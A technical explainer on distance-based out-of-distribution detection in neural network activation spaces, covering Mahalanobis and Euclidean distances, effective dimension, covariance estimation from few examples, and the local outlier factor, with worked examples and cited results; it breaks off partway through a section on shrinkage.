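# Distance-based out-of-distribution detection in high-dimensional, correlated activation spaces

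## How distance behaves when activations are correlated

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that a neural network's input comes from a different source than the network's training data. Most classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels, so they either give an unfamiliar object one of those labels or fail to detect it. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driving system whose training images contain cars and pedestrians but no kangaroos. The paper distinguishes new kinds of object (semantic shift) from familiar objects under new conditions, such as different weather or visual style (covariate shift). OOD detection mainly concerns semantic shift.

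Many detectors use distance. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called activations, and an unfamiliar input's activations often lie far from those of familiar inputs. Distance can be defined in several ways, however. Each list has hundreds or thousands of entries that tend to rise and fall together, and ordinary Euclidean distance has some odd properties in such a space. Most of these properties can be worked out by hand.

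### From activations to a decision

A distance-based detector starts with a choice of layer, very often the last one before the network's output. Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, describe a standard way to read a layer, which is to attach a small function called a forward hook. The hook copies out the layer's values whenever data pass through, without altering the network. Those values, arranged in a single list, are the input's activation vector, and its coordinates are the features. Convolutional layers produce a grid of values for each feature. One common approach is to average each grid into a single value first, as Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) did for 568 network layers in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*.

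Next the engineer passes known in-distribution inputs through the network and keeps their activation vectors as the reference set. Some detectors keep only a summary of this set, such as its mean and covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of features varies together. The detector scores a new input by some measure of how far its activation vector at the same layer lies from the reference set, and flags the input if the score is above a threshold. The usual way to set the threshold needs no OOD data. The engineer scores some in-distribution inputs that are not in the reference set and picks the value that 95% of those scores fall below.

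Testing a detector requires OOD data. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025), Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz used the training images of ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, as the reference set and its separate validation images as the in-distribution test inputs. The OOD inputs came from five other image collections, one of them made up of textures. They measured how well each detector distinguished the validation images from each of the five collections separately.

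Papers mostly report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random in-distribution one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. A detector can look good on AUROC and much worse on FPR95. For example, if both groups have normally distributed scores with equal standard deviations, and their means are two standard deviations apart, AUROC is 92% but FPR95 is 36%.

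Results also depend on how much the OOD inputs differ from the training data. For a network that classifies dog breeds, a breed missing from the training set is a near OOD input because it closely resembles the training data. Random noise and satellite pictures are far OOD inputs because they hardly resemble it. A detector can be excellent on far OOD inputs and mediocre on near ones, and averaging over both hides this difference.

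### Four distances and a change of coordinates

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance of school geometry. For activation vectors x and y with d features each,

‖x − y‖² = Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)².

Every feature enters in its raw units, so a feature that ranges over hundreds will swamp one that ranges between 0 and 1. Standardised Euclidean distance repairs this by dividing each squared difference by that feature's variance sᵢ² in the reference set:

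Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / sᵢ².

That corrects for differences in units but not for correlation. If fifty features all follow the image's brightness, a difference in brightness still counts fifty times.

Cosine distance compares directions only. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and cosine distance is 1 minus that. Two vectors that point the same way have cosine distance 0 however much their lengths differ. There is a close link to Euclidean distance. Feature normalisation means dividing each activation vector by its length, which leaves a vector u of length 1. For two such vectors,

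‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u·v = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

As a check, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have cosine 0.6 and squared distance 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8, which matches the formula for unit vectors, 2 − 2 × 0.6. Euclidean and cosine distance therefore rank neighbours identically after normalisation. Whether to discard the lengths is an empirical question, and the answer varies between networks.

Mahalanobis distance takes the correlations into account. With μ for the mean of the reference set and C for its covariance matrix,

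M²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ).

The formula is easier to read in other coordinates. Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors u₁, …, u_d, along which the data vary independently of one another in the sense of having zero correlation. The variances along them are the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d. In those coordinates

M²(x) = Σᵢ (uᵢ · (x − μ))² / λᵢ.

Mahalanobis distance measures the deviation along each principal direction in units of the reference data's spread in that direction. A small step in a direction where the reference data barely vary can therefore add more to the distance than a large step where they vary a lot. The method is designed to do this, but dividing by a very small eigenvalue of the covariance matrix also magnifies any error in that eigenvalue.

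The common version for classifiers uses one mean per class. Janiak and colleagues define it as the smallest distance from x to any class mean. Every distance uses the same covariance matrix, computed from all classes together after subtracting each activation's class mean. This version assumes that each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape and orientation.

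Whitening transforms the activation vectors so that Euclidean distance between them equals Mahalanobis distance between the originals. It rotates the vectors into the eigenvector basis and divides each new coordinate by √λᵢ, which makes the features uncorrelated with equal variance.

All these formulas can measure the distance to a centre or to individual members of the reference set. Nearest-neighbour detectors use them in the second way, scoring a new vector by its distance to the k-th closest reference vector, called the k-th-neighbour distance. This method makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud, but it still requires choosing a distance formula, because that choice determines which reference vectors are closest.

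### Two features with correlation 0.9

Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, so in familiar data they are usually both high or both low. The point (2, −2) breaks this pattern, but it is as far from the centre as (2, 2). Both points have a Euclidean distance of √8 ≈ 2.83, and their standardised distance is the same because the variances are already 1.

The eigenvectors are the two diagonals. Along (1, 1) the variance is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and along (1, −1) it is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Each point lies entirely on one diagonal, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is just 8 divided by the variance there:

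- for (2, 2), 8 / 1.9 ≈ 4.21, a distance of about 2.05;
- for (2, −2), 8 / 0.1 = 80, a distance of about 8.94.

If the data are Gaussian, about one familiar input in eight has a larger Mahalanobis distance than (2, 2). For (2, −2), the share is roughly 4 in 10¹⁸. Neither value of (2, −2) is unusual on its own, but the combination is extremely rare. No threshold on Euclidean distance can separate the two points, because both are equally far from the mean.

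### Distance concentration

With two features, only the choice of distance measure matters, but with two thousand, an effect called distance concentration matters too. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* that, under broad conditions, the nearest and farthest points in a data set end up at almost the same distance from a query point as the number of dimensions grows.

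Their theorem looks at the distance from a random query to a random data point, raised to some fixed power p and divided by its own average. If the variance of that ratio goes to zero as the dimension m increases, then for every ε > 0, however small,

P[ DMAX ≤ (1 + ε) DMIN ] → 1,

where DMIN and DMAX are the distances from the query to its nearest and farthest data points. The number of data points stays fixed throughout. In simulations Beyer and colleagues found the effect with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

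The condition does not require the features to be independent, and the paper's examples show that correlation alone does not determine whether distances concentrate. When all features are identical copies of one another, the data lie on a line, so the problem is effectively one-dimensional and distances do not concentrate. Distances do concentrate in another example, where each feature equals half the previous one plus a new random component, even though every feature is correlated with every other. They also concentrate when the features are independent and the i-th has variance 1/i, which is more surprising because one would expect the first few features to dominate.

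Distance concentration means that the gap between the farthest and nearest points becomes small relative to the distances themselves. Hinneburg, Aggarwal and Keim (2000), in *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?*, pointed out that for Euclidean distance the absolute gap tends to a constant while the distances grow like √d. A detector compares scores with a threshold, so it can work with a gap that is tiny relative to the distances, as long as the gap is large relative to the ordinary variation of the scores. Much of the confusion about high-dimensional distance comes from mixing up these two comparisons.

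#### Effective dimension

For Gaussian data there is an exact formula for how much distances vary, and it explains why Beyer and colleagues' correlated examples went different ways. Draw two independent vectors x and y from a Gaussian with covariance eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d. Their difference has twice the covariance, so along the i-th eigenvector it has variance 2λᵢ, and

‖x − y‖² = Σᵢ 2λᵢ zᵢ²,

with independent standard normal variables zᵢ. Each zᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2. The squared distance therefore has mean 2 Σλᵢ and variance 8 Σλᵢ². Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative spread:

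√(8 Σλᵢ²) / (2 Σλᵢ) = √(2 / D), where D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

D is the effective dimension, called the participation ratio in much of the literature. It is a soft count of the directions that carry the variance. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that the formula returns D when D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and that one extra, very small eigenvalue barely changes the result, although it raises the rank of the matrix by one. In Elmoznino and Bonner's example of three neurons, the effective dimension is close to 1 when the neurons are highly correlated and 3 when variance is equal in all directions. For the two features with correlation 0.9, it is 4 / 3.62 ≈ 1.1.

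With p = 2 and Gaussian data, Beyer and colleagues' condition is equivalent to D growing without limit. The number of features itself does not appear in the condition. The following values, all for 2,000 features, come directly from the formula.

| How the 2,000 features vary | Effective dimension | Relative spread of squared distances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal variance, no correlation | 2,000 | 3.2% |
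| Equal variance, correlation 0.5 with the next feature, 0.25 with the one after, and so on | 1,200 | 4.1% |
| Equal variance, correlation 0.1 between every pair | 95 | 14% |
| No correlation, variance of the i-th feature 1/i | 41 | 22% |
| Equal variance, correlation 0.5 between every pair | 4.0 | 71% |

Neighbouring features correlate at 0.5 in both the second and last rows. If that correlation fades within a few features, over a thousand effectively independent directions remain, but if every pair of features correlates at 0.5, there are about four.

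The next calculation reuses the arithmetic behind the last row, so it is shown here. With unit variances and correlation 0.5 between every pair of features, the covariance matrix has one large eigenvalue, 1 + 1,999 × 0.5 = 1,000.5, for the common direction in which all features rise together. The other 1,999 eigenvalues are all 0.5. All 2,000 eigenvalues sum to 2,000 and their squares sum to 1,001,500, so D = 2,000² / 1,001,500 ≈ 3.99. As d increases, D approaches 1/0.5² = 4, so these distances never concentrate.

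Data like this can be generated from one hidden quantity that affects every feature, plus independent noise in each feature. Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved the converse of Beyer and colleagues' theorem and applied it to a family of such models, in which hidden variables combine linearly. They found that Euclidean distance need not concentrate in these models, however many dimensions there are.

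### Why the extra contrast need not help

Euclidean distance can fail to detect OOD inputs even when correlation preserves the contrast between distances, because that contrast can come almost entirely from one direction. In the last row of the table, the common direction accounts for more than 99.9% of the variance in squared distances. Two familiar inputs are far apart there because they differ in the one hidden quantity behind that direction, and an OOD input need not differ from familiar ones in that quantity at all.

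In this example, the OOD data have the same covariance as the familiar data, but their mean is shifted by a vector of length 8. We measure the resulting change in the average score in units of the standard deviation of familiar inputs' scores.

The squared Euclidean distance of a familiar input from the centre has mean Σλᵢ = 2,000 and standard deviation √(2 Σλᵢ²). The shift raises the mean by 8² = 64, whatever its direction. Without correlation, the standard deviation is √4,000 ≈ 63.2, so the mean rises by about 1.0 standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is √2,003,000 ≈ 1,415, so the same increase is only about 0.045 standard deviations.

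Squared Mahalanobis distance has mean 2,000 and standard deviation 63.2 in both cases, because dividing by λᵢ removes the effect of the covariance. How much the shift adds to it depends on the shift's direction. A shift perpendicular to the common direction, where every variance is 0.5, adds 64 / 0.5 = 128, or 2.0 standard deviations. A shift along the common direction adds 64 / 1,000.5 ≈ 0.064, or about 0.001 standard deviations.

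| Familiar data and direction of the shift | Squared Euclidean distance moves by | Squared Mahalanobis distance moves by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrelated, any direction | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correlation 0.5, perpendicular to the common direction | 0.045 | 2.0 |
| Correlation 0.5, along the common direction | 0.045 | 0.001 |

A move of 1.0 gives an AUROC of about 76% and an FPR95 of about 74%, and a move of 2.0 gives about 92% and 37%. With a move of 0.045, the AUROC stays within about five points of chance.

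The failures in the bottom row and the middle row have different causes. Along the common direction, familiar inputs have a standard deviation of √1,000.5 ≈ 31.6, so a shift of 8 is only a quarter of a standard deviation. Even a detector that knew the direction of the shift in advance could barely detect it. Perpendicular to the common direction, the standard deviation is 0.71, so a shift of 8 is more than eleven standard deviations. That shift is easy to detect in principle, but Euclidean distance obscures it because the distance is dominated by irrelevant variation along the common direction.

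(Mahalanobis distance also wastes a lot of it, incidentally. It adds up 1,999 directions that contain only noise along with the one that contains the shift, which is why eleven standard deviations come out as two.)

A change in spread affects these distances much like a change in position does. If the OOD data keep the same mean but all their variances are 10% larger, squared Mahalanobis distance rises by 3.2 standard deviations with or without correlation. Squared Euclidean distance rises by 3.2 standard deviations without correlation, but by only 0.14 with it.

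Strong contrast between distances in the reference set does not make a distance measure better at OOD detection, because an OOD input has to stand out from that variation. Whitening makes every eigenvalue equal, so the effective dimension of the whitened data is the full 2,000, and squared distances between whitened vectors differ by only about 3%. Mahalanobis distance therefore has the lowest contrast of the available measures on these data, yet it is the one that detects the perpendicular shift.

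The example favours Mahalanobis distance because the covariance is known exactly and the data form a single Gaussian cloud. It also puts Euclidean distance at a slight disadvantage by measuring from the centre. A nearest-neighbour detector with a large reference set tends to find neighbours that match the new input along the common direction, which cancels much of that direction's contribution to the distance. Beyer and colleagues made a related point about data that fall into tight clusters. If the query belongs to one of the clusters, that cluster stands out as close even in high dimensions, though its members are hard to rank by distance. A good classifier pushes its activations towards such clusters, one for each class.

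### The effective dimension of real vision networks

Real activations lie between the extremes of the table. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) note in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* that in many networks the covariance eigenvalues roughly follow a power law, with λᵢ proportional to i^(−α) and α often near 1. The fourth row of the table shows the case α = 1, where the effective dimension is 41 out of 2,000.

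Direct measurements agree on the order of magnitude. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) computed the effective dimension for 170 pretrained vision models on six image collections. The average on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 51.6, which would mean a relative spread of about 20% if the activations were Gaussian. The image model DINOv2 had the highest value of any model family on that set, 99.0. DINOv2 reached 227.9 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, but only 16.1 on the satellite images of EuroSAT. A single direction carried 21% of the variance on EuroSAT, compared with 4.5% on CIFAR-10. Under the same Gaussian assumption, DINOv2's distances would have a relative spread of about 9% on CIFAR-100 and 35% on EuroSAT. Effective dimension depends on both the network and the data, so a value measured for one pair is a poor guide to the value for another.

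*Learning Efficient Coding of Natural Images with Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations* (2023) gives figures for one architecture, ResNet-50, whose last layer before the output has 2,048 features. Six versions, each trained on unlabelled images by a different method, had effective dimensions between 124.6 and 279.2 on ImageNet's validation images, and fitted exponents between 1.04 and 1.44. A pure power law with those exponents would give an effective dimension below 41, so the largest eigenvalues must fall off more slowly than the fitted law suggests, and the exponent alone is not a reliable guide to effective dimension.

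Sample size matters as well. Chun and colleagues show that the plain estimate of D from P inputs comes out too low. When every feature of a layer is on record and the only sampling is of inputs, their approximation reduces to

1 / D_estimated ≈ 1 / P + 1 / D.

If the true value is 100, the estimate is about 50 with 100 inputs and about 99 with 10,000. Having too few inputs causes far larger errors in the inverse covariance matrix used to compute Mahalanobis distance.

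These figures are pooled, so they mix the variation within each class with the distances between class means. A detector with a shared covariance subtracts the class means first, so it works with a different spectrum. Because real activations cluster by class and have heavier or lighter tails than a Gaussian, √(2/D) is only a rough guide to their contrast.

### When neighbours stay informative under noise

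In *The Curse Revisited*, Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021) studied whether a vector's nearest neighbour stays the same when noise is added. They write each observed vector as a true position plus noise, where the noise is independent and has the same symmetric distribution in every feature. For a point x with a nearer neighbour y and a farther neighbour z, they ask how often y is still nearer to x after noise is added to all three.

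For large d the probability is approximately Φ(ζ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In the simplest case x and y have the same true position, and with G for the true squared distance from x to z the formula becomes

ζ = G / √( 2d (m₄ + 3σ⁴) + 8σ²G ),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in each feature and m₄ its fourth moment (3σ⁴ for Gaussian noise). The numerator is the signal. The denominator is the amount by which noise alone makes the two squared distances differ, and it grows like √d.

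With 2,000 features and Gaussian noise of variance 1, if z is truly 8 away, G is 64 and the noise term is √24,512 ≈ 157, so the right neighbour is measured as closer only 66% of the time. If z is truly 20 away, G is 400 and the right neighbour is measured as closer 99% of the time, even though the measured distances are similar. Noise puts x and y about 63 apart, although their true positions coincide, and it puts x and z about 66 apart.

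In general, if the gap between the true squared distances grows faster than √d, the probability of ranking the neighbours correctly tends to 1. If it grows more slowly, the probability tends to one half. The strength of the noise does not affect these limits. Vandaele and colleagues tested this with points whose differences fade from one feature to the next at an adjustable rate, using up to 10,000 dimensions and 5,000 draws of the noise. Contrast went to zero whenever the differences faded, consistent with Beyer and colleagues' theorem. But the observed neighbours became correct when the gap grew faster than √d and random when it grew more slowly.

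Reducing the number of dimensions first did not avoid the problem. They ran six standard methods, including principal component analysis, on noisy points from a line and checked whether each could recover the points' order. Performance rose with the dimension on one side of the same boundary and fell on the other. The exception was an autoencoder, a small neural network that had trouble converging in high dimensions.

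Independent noise is the assumption that fits activations worst. For Gaussian noise with covariance eigenvalues λᵢ, the leading term under the root changes from 12dσ⁴ to 12 Σλᵢ². In the example with correlation 0.5 between every pair, this raises the noise term from about 155 to about 3,470, which is far larger than the gap of 64. Whitening brings the noise term back to about 155. If the gap is perpendicular to the common direction, whitening also doubles it to 128, and the right neighbour is then closer 79% of the time, more often than without correlation. That figure assumes whitening with the true covariance matrix, which practitioners have to estimate.

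## The Wrocław study of covariance estimated from too few examples

A covariance matrix for 2,000 features contains about two million distinct numbers, and a Mahalanobis detector has to estimate all of them from its reference set. In 2022, three computer scientists at Wrocław University of Science and Technology examined what happens when the reference set is too small for this. They focused on a popular detector introduced four years earlier.

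### The detector of 2018

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied Mahalanobis distance, with class means and a shared covariance, to ordinary image classifiers without retraining them.

They had an algebraic reason to expect Gaussian classes. Most classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns the last layer's values into class probabilities. Suppose class c is Gaussian with mean μ_c, makes up a share p_c of the data, and has the same covariance C as every other class. Then the probability of class c, given an activation vector x, is proportional to

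exp( μ_cᵀ C⁻¹ x − ½ μ_cᵀ C⁻¹ μ_c + log p_c ),

which is a softmax classifier with weights C⁻¹μ_c. The implication runs in one direction only, since a softmax classifier can also fit data of many other shapes. The algebra also drops the term xᵀC⁻¹x, which is the same for every class and cancels. That term is what makes the distance large for an input far from every class, so the classifier's probabilities carry no information about the quantity the detector relies on most.

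The method still worked well. With a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and OOD inputs from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the plain version reached an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for a detector that used the classifier's highest class probability. Two additions raised it to 99.1%. The first changed each image slightly to reduce its distance to the nearest class, which further separated in-distribution from OOD images. The second combined scores from several layers in a weighted sum. Both needed tuning, and Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from the same OOD collection as the test. When they tuned on deliberately distorted in-distribution images instead, the AUROC on SVHN fell from 98.4% to 84.4% for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

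Lee and colleagues also reported that detection stayed strong when they trained the network on fewer images. But their ResNet had only 512 features, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the full set had about a hundred examples per feature. Larger networks with a separate covariance matrix for each class have far fewer examples per feature.

### Familiar data that look far away

In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) began with a known distribution. They drew n training vectors from a Gaussian with d uncorrelated features of variance 1, fitted a mean and a covariance matrix to them, and then drew n fresh vectors from the same Gaussian. Their main case had 2,000 features, about as many as the last layer of a ResNet-101, and 5,000 examples, about as many as one CIFAR-10 class. The fresh vectors lay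 much further from the fitted model than the training vectors did.

The size of the gap follows from a short calculation. For training data, the average squared distance to the fitted model is exactly d, whatever the data look like, because the same vectors supply both the deviations and the matrix that rescales them. For fresh Gaussian data it is approximately

d / (1 − d/n).

With d = 2,000 and n = 5,000, the typical squared distance for fresh data is 3,333, so the typical distance is about 57.7, compared with √2,000 ≈ 44.7 in training. The fresh-data distance falls to about 47.1 with 20,000 examples and 45.6 with 50,000.

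The cause is the spread of the estimated eigenvalues. Every direction in this simulation has a true variance of 1, but the eigenvalues of a matrix fitted to 5,000 examples range from about 0.14 to 2.7. Some directions look narrow only because the training vectors happened to vary little along them. Fresh vectors vary as much there as anywhere else, but the formula divides their squared deviations by as little as 0.14. Gavish, Talmon and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension*, make the same point about noisy data in general. Inverting the matrix greatly magnifies errors in small eigenvalues, and the distance can fail completely when there are about as many examples as features.

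Maciejewski and colleagues also tried the minimum covariance determinant, an estimator designed to resist outliers. It made the gap larger, even with more than five examples per feature, probably because it fits the covariance matrix to only a subset of the examples.

From these distances they concluded that a detector with one matrix per class cannot recognise OOD inputs at distances below about 62 when it has 5,000 examples, or about 50 when it has 20,000. Those figures are the upper end of the distances for fresh data, and they overstate the problem because distances for OOD inputs are inflated too. Setting the threshold on in-distribution inputs outside the reference set corrects for most of this inflation. If the threshold were set on the training distances instead, the detector would reject nearly every new in-distribution input.

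### What the shortage costs

More importantly, estimation error can hide a real difference. Maciejewski and colleagues shifted the OOD data by a vector of length 8 and left everything else unchanged. They measured separation with Welch's t statistic, the difference between two group means divided by its standard error. The statistic rose from 39 with 5,000 examples to 154 with 50,000.

Most of that rise comes from the larger test sets, not the detector. The test sets grew along with the training sets, and a standard error shrinks as the number of test points grows. Converting the statistic to standard deviations of the scores removes this effect.

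| Training examples | Welch statistic | Separation in standard deviations | AUROC this implies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 39 | 0.78 | 71% |
| 20,000 | 95 | 0.95 | 75% |
| 50,000 | 154 | 0.97 | 75% |
| Covariance known exactly | – | 1.01 | 76% |

These values agree with a simple formula for Gaussian data. Estimation error multiplies the effect of the shift by 1/(1 − d/n) but multiplies the spread of the scores by that factor to the power 1.5, so for a shift of length r in uncorrelated data the separation is about

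(r² / √(2d)) · √(1 − d/n).

At 5,000 examples the second factor is 0.77, so estimation error lowers AUROC by about five points. Most of the difficulty comes from the shift being small relative to the noise in 2,000 directions. The loss from estimation error becomes severe only as n approaches d, where the second factor goes to zero. With a shift of 32, the separation is about 12 standard deviations even at 5,000 examples, and Maciejewski and colleagues found that such data stand out clearly.

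In a further experiment, 1,000 of the 2,000 in-distribution features had a correlation of 0.5, with 20,000 examples and the same shift of 8. The Welch statistic rose from 95 to 1,278. This does not prove that correlation makes OOD inputs easier to detect, because the OOD data stayed uncorrelated, so the two groups differed in correlation structure as well as in position.

In the correlated version, 999 directions have variance 0.5 in the familiar data and 1 in the OOD data. That mismatch alone raises the average squared distance by about 1,000, while the shift adds at most 128. Without the shift, the statistic would still be roughly 1,170. The experiment shows that Mahalanobis distance is very sensitive to broken correlations, which is useful when OOD inputs break them, but not that it detects a shifted mean thirteen times better. The statistic for the gap between training and fresh familiar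 data was 330 in both versions, because correlation doesn't affect the d/(1 − d/n) formula.

### The local outlier factor

One way around the problem is to avoid estimating a covariance matrix at all. The Wrocław group's alternative was the local outlier factor, which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF* (2000), designed for data with clusters of different densities. In such data, one distance can be normal in a sparse cluster and suspicious beside a dense one. The calculation has four steps:

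1. For each reference vector o, find k-dist(o), the distance from o to its k-th nearest neighbour.
2. For a point p and each of its k nearest neighbours o, compute the reachability distance, reach(p, o) = max{ k-dist(o), ‖p − o‖ }. The maximum smooths out random variation among points very close to o.
3. Average the reachability distances from p to its k neighbours and take the inverse. The result is the local density of p, lrd(p).
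4. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by that of p:

LOF(p) = (1/k) Σ_o lrd(o) / lrd(p).

Suppose a new point has an average reachability distance of 3. If its neighbours' average is 2, the point's local outlier factor is (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5. If its neighbours' average is also 3, the factor is 1. Breunig and colleagues proved that points deep inside a tight cluster score close to 1.

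The group had proposed the method for neural networks a year earlier. In *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2021) replaced the Mahalanobis score in Lee and colleagues' detector with the local outlier factor. They kept the weighted sum over layers but dropped the change to the input image. They used k = 20 and reported that the choice of k made little difference. For a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, AUROC rose from 90.5% to 92.4%. A version with cosine distance and a separate model for each class reached 93.2%.

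With ImageNet as the familiar data and unseen ImageNet classes as the OOD set, the gain was half a point on the ResNet-101 and zero on a second network, EfficientNet-B3. With only the last layer, the local outlier factor fell to about 89% on both networks, below the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector's 93.7% and 98.1%. Combining layers therefore mattered more in these tests than the choice between the two scores. Tuning the layer weights still required OOD examples.

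The 2022 paper compared Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor in a simulation. The familiar data formed two Gaussian clusters with uncorrelated features, and the OOD cluster lay at a distance of 8 from the nearer one. With 2,000 features and 1,000 training examples per cluster, Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance fell to an AUROC of about 50%, while the local outlier factor stayed above 80%. With 10,000 examples per cluster, the local outlier factor's AUROC barely changed, and that of Mahalanobis distance came close to it.

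At the collapse, two clusters of 1,000 supplied 2,000 examples for 2,000 features, so d/n was 1 and the formula above gives a separation of zero. Subtracting the two estimated means also leaves the covariance matrix without a true inverse. The earlier paper reported the same collapse at 1,000 features, again with 1,000 examples per class.

Both simulations also suited the local outlier factor, which used Euclidean distance. With uncorrelated features of equal variance, Euclidean distance is already the correct Mahalanobis distance, and simply measuring it to the cluster mean would give an AUROC of about 76%. Correlated features would have been a harder test. (The shift lengthens distances between points by less than 1% here, so an outlier's factor is only about 1.01. A threshold has to come from held-out scores, because the rule that outliers score "above 1" is of little use.)

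### Two trained networks

Maciejewski and colleagues then tested five measures on real activations. They trained a ResNet-101 with 2,048 features on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 with 1,664 features on CIFAR-100. The OOD inputs were random noise images, SVHN, and the CIFAR dataset not used to train the network. Four of the measures were distances to the nearest class mean, and the fifth was the local outlier factor. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

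| Network and OOD set | Euclidean | Standardised Euclidean | Mahalanobis, shared covariance | Mahalanobis, one matrix per class | Local outlier factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101, noise | 98.8 | 94.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-101, SVHN | 93.0 | 86.6 | 91.1 | 89.3 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 78.2 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| DenseNet-169, noise | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.9 |
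| DenseNet-169, SVHN | 75.2 | 85.9 | 81.8 | 81.3 | 83.5 |
| DenseNet-169, CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 73.4 |

Against SVHN, plain Euclidean distance ties for first place on one network and comes last on the other, and standardised Euclidean distance does the reverse. Maciejewski and colleagues concluded that no measure is best in general, and Walkowiak, Szyc and Maciejewski reached the same conclusion in 2023. The local outlier factor is the most consistent of the five, never more than about four points behind the best measure, while Euclidean distance once falls almost eleven points behind.

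The results on noise images are consistent with the correlation experiment. Both versions of Mahalanobis distance detect these images perfectly, as expected if noise breaks the correlations of real photographs. Standardised Euclidean distance ignores correlations, and on the ResNet-101 its FPR95 for noise is 54%, despite an AUROC of 94.6%. *COMBOOD* (2026), which combines Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance, likewise describes the Mahalanobis part as especially effective for far OOD inputs.

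Estimation error does not explain the near OOD results, however. When the OOD set is the other CIFAR collection, the shared covariance performs worst on both networks, even though it is better estimated than the separate full matrices. It is estimated from all 50,000 training images and has a loss factor √(1 − d/n) of about 0.98. The ResNet-101's separate matrices use 5,000 images each and have a factor of 0.77, but they beat the shared matrix by almost eight points. The DenseNet-169's separate matrices use 500 images each for 1,664 features, so they need a substitute for the inverse, and they still beat the shared matrix by almost four points.

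Something other than the shortage of examples must be hurting the shared version. The classes may have different shapes, or the OOD images may differ from familiar ones mainly in directions of large variance, which Mahalanobis distance scales down. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

The predicted gap between training and test data appeared on real activations. Averaged over the CIFAR-10 classes, the Welch statistic comparing training and test distances was about 40 with one covariance matrix per class and about 9 for each of the other three distances. Euclidean distance showed a gap even though it uses no covariance matrix, presumably because the network had fitted its training images closely.

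All these results come from one trained copy of each network. Szyc (2022), in *Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, warned that a slightly different state of the same model can drastically change a detector's performance. Differences of one or two points in the table therefore mean little.

### Remedies and what they discard

Sharing one covariance matrix across classes multiplies the number of examples used to estimate it by the number of classes. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) notes that this can help when each class has fewer examples than features, but argues for reducing the number of dimensions instead. A shared matrix discards each class's own shape, which can carry real information. In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, Linderman,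 Chen and Linderman (2025) compared the covariance matrices of ImageNet's thousand classes in a vision transformer and found that they differed by more than sampling error could explain. Much of the difference was in overall size, with some classes more spread out than average in nearly every direction.

Their remedy is a statistical prior that pulls each class's covariance matrix towards the shared one, with a strength learned from the data. Their scores also compare each class with a broad background distribution, as relative Mahalanobis distance does. On CIFAR-10, with 512 features and 5,000 images per class, the prior raised AUROC for near OOD inputs from 89.8% with a fully shared matrix to 90.6%. On ImageNet, with 768 features and at most 1,300 images per class, a full matrix for every class overfitted even with the prior, and AUROC fell from 79.3% to 70.7%.

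A diagonal covariance matrix keeps each feature's variance but discards all correlations, which turns Mahalanobis distance into standardised Euclidean distance. It has 2,000 numbers to estimate, compared with two million for a full matrix. Linderman and colleagues improved on this by first rotating the activations into the eigenvectors of the shared covariance, so their diagonal matrices discarded only the correlations specific to each class. On ImageNet, this version reached 80.6% for near OOD inputs, slightly above the shared matrix, but was about two points worse for far OOD inputs.

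**Shrinkage** mixes the estimated matrix Ĉ with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

C_shrunk = (1 − α) Ĉ + α (tr Ĉ / d) I,

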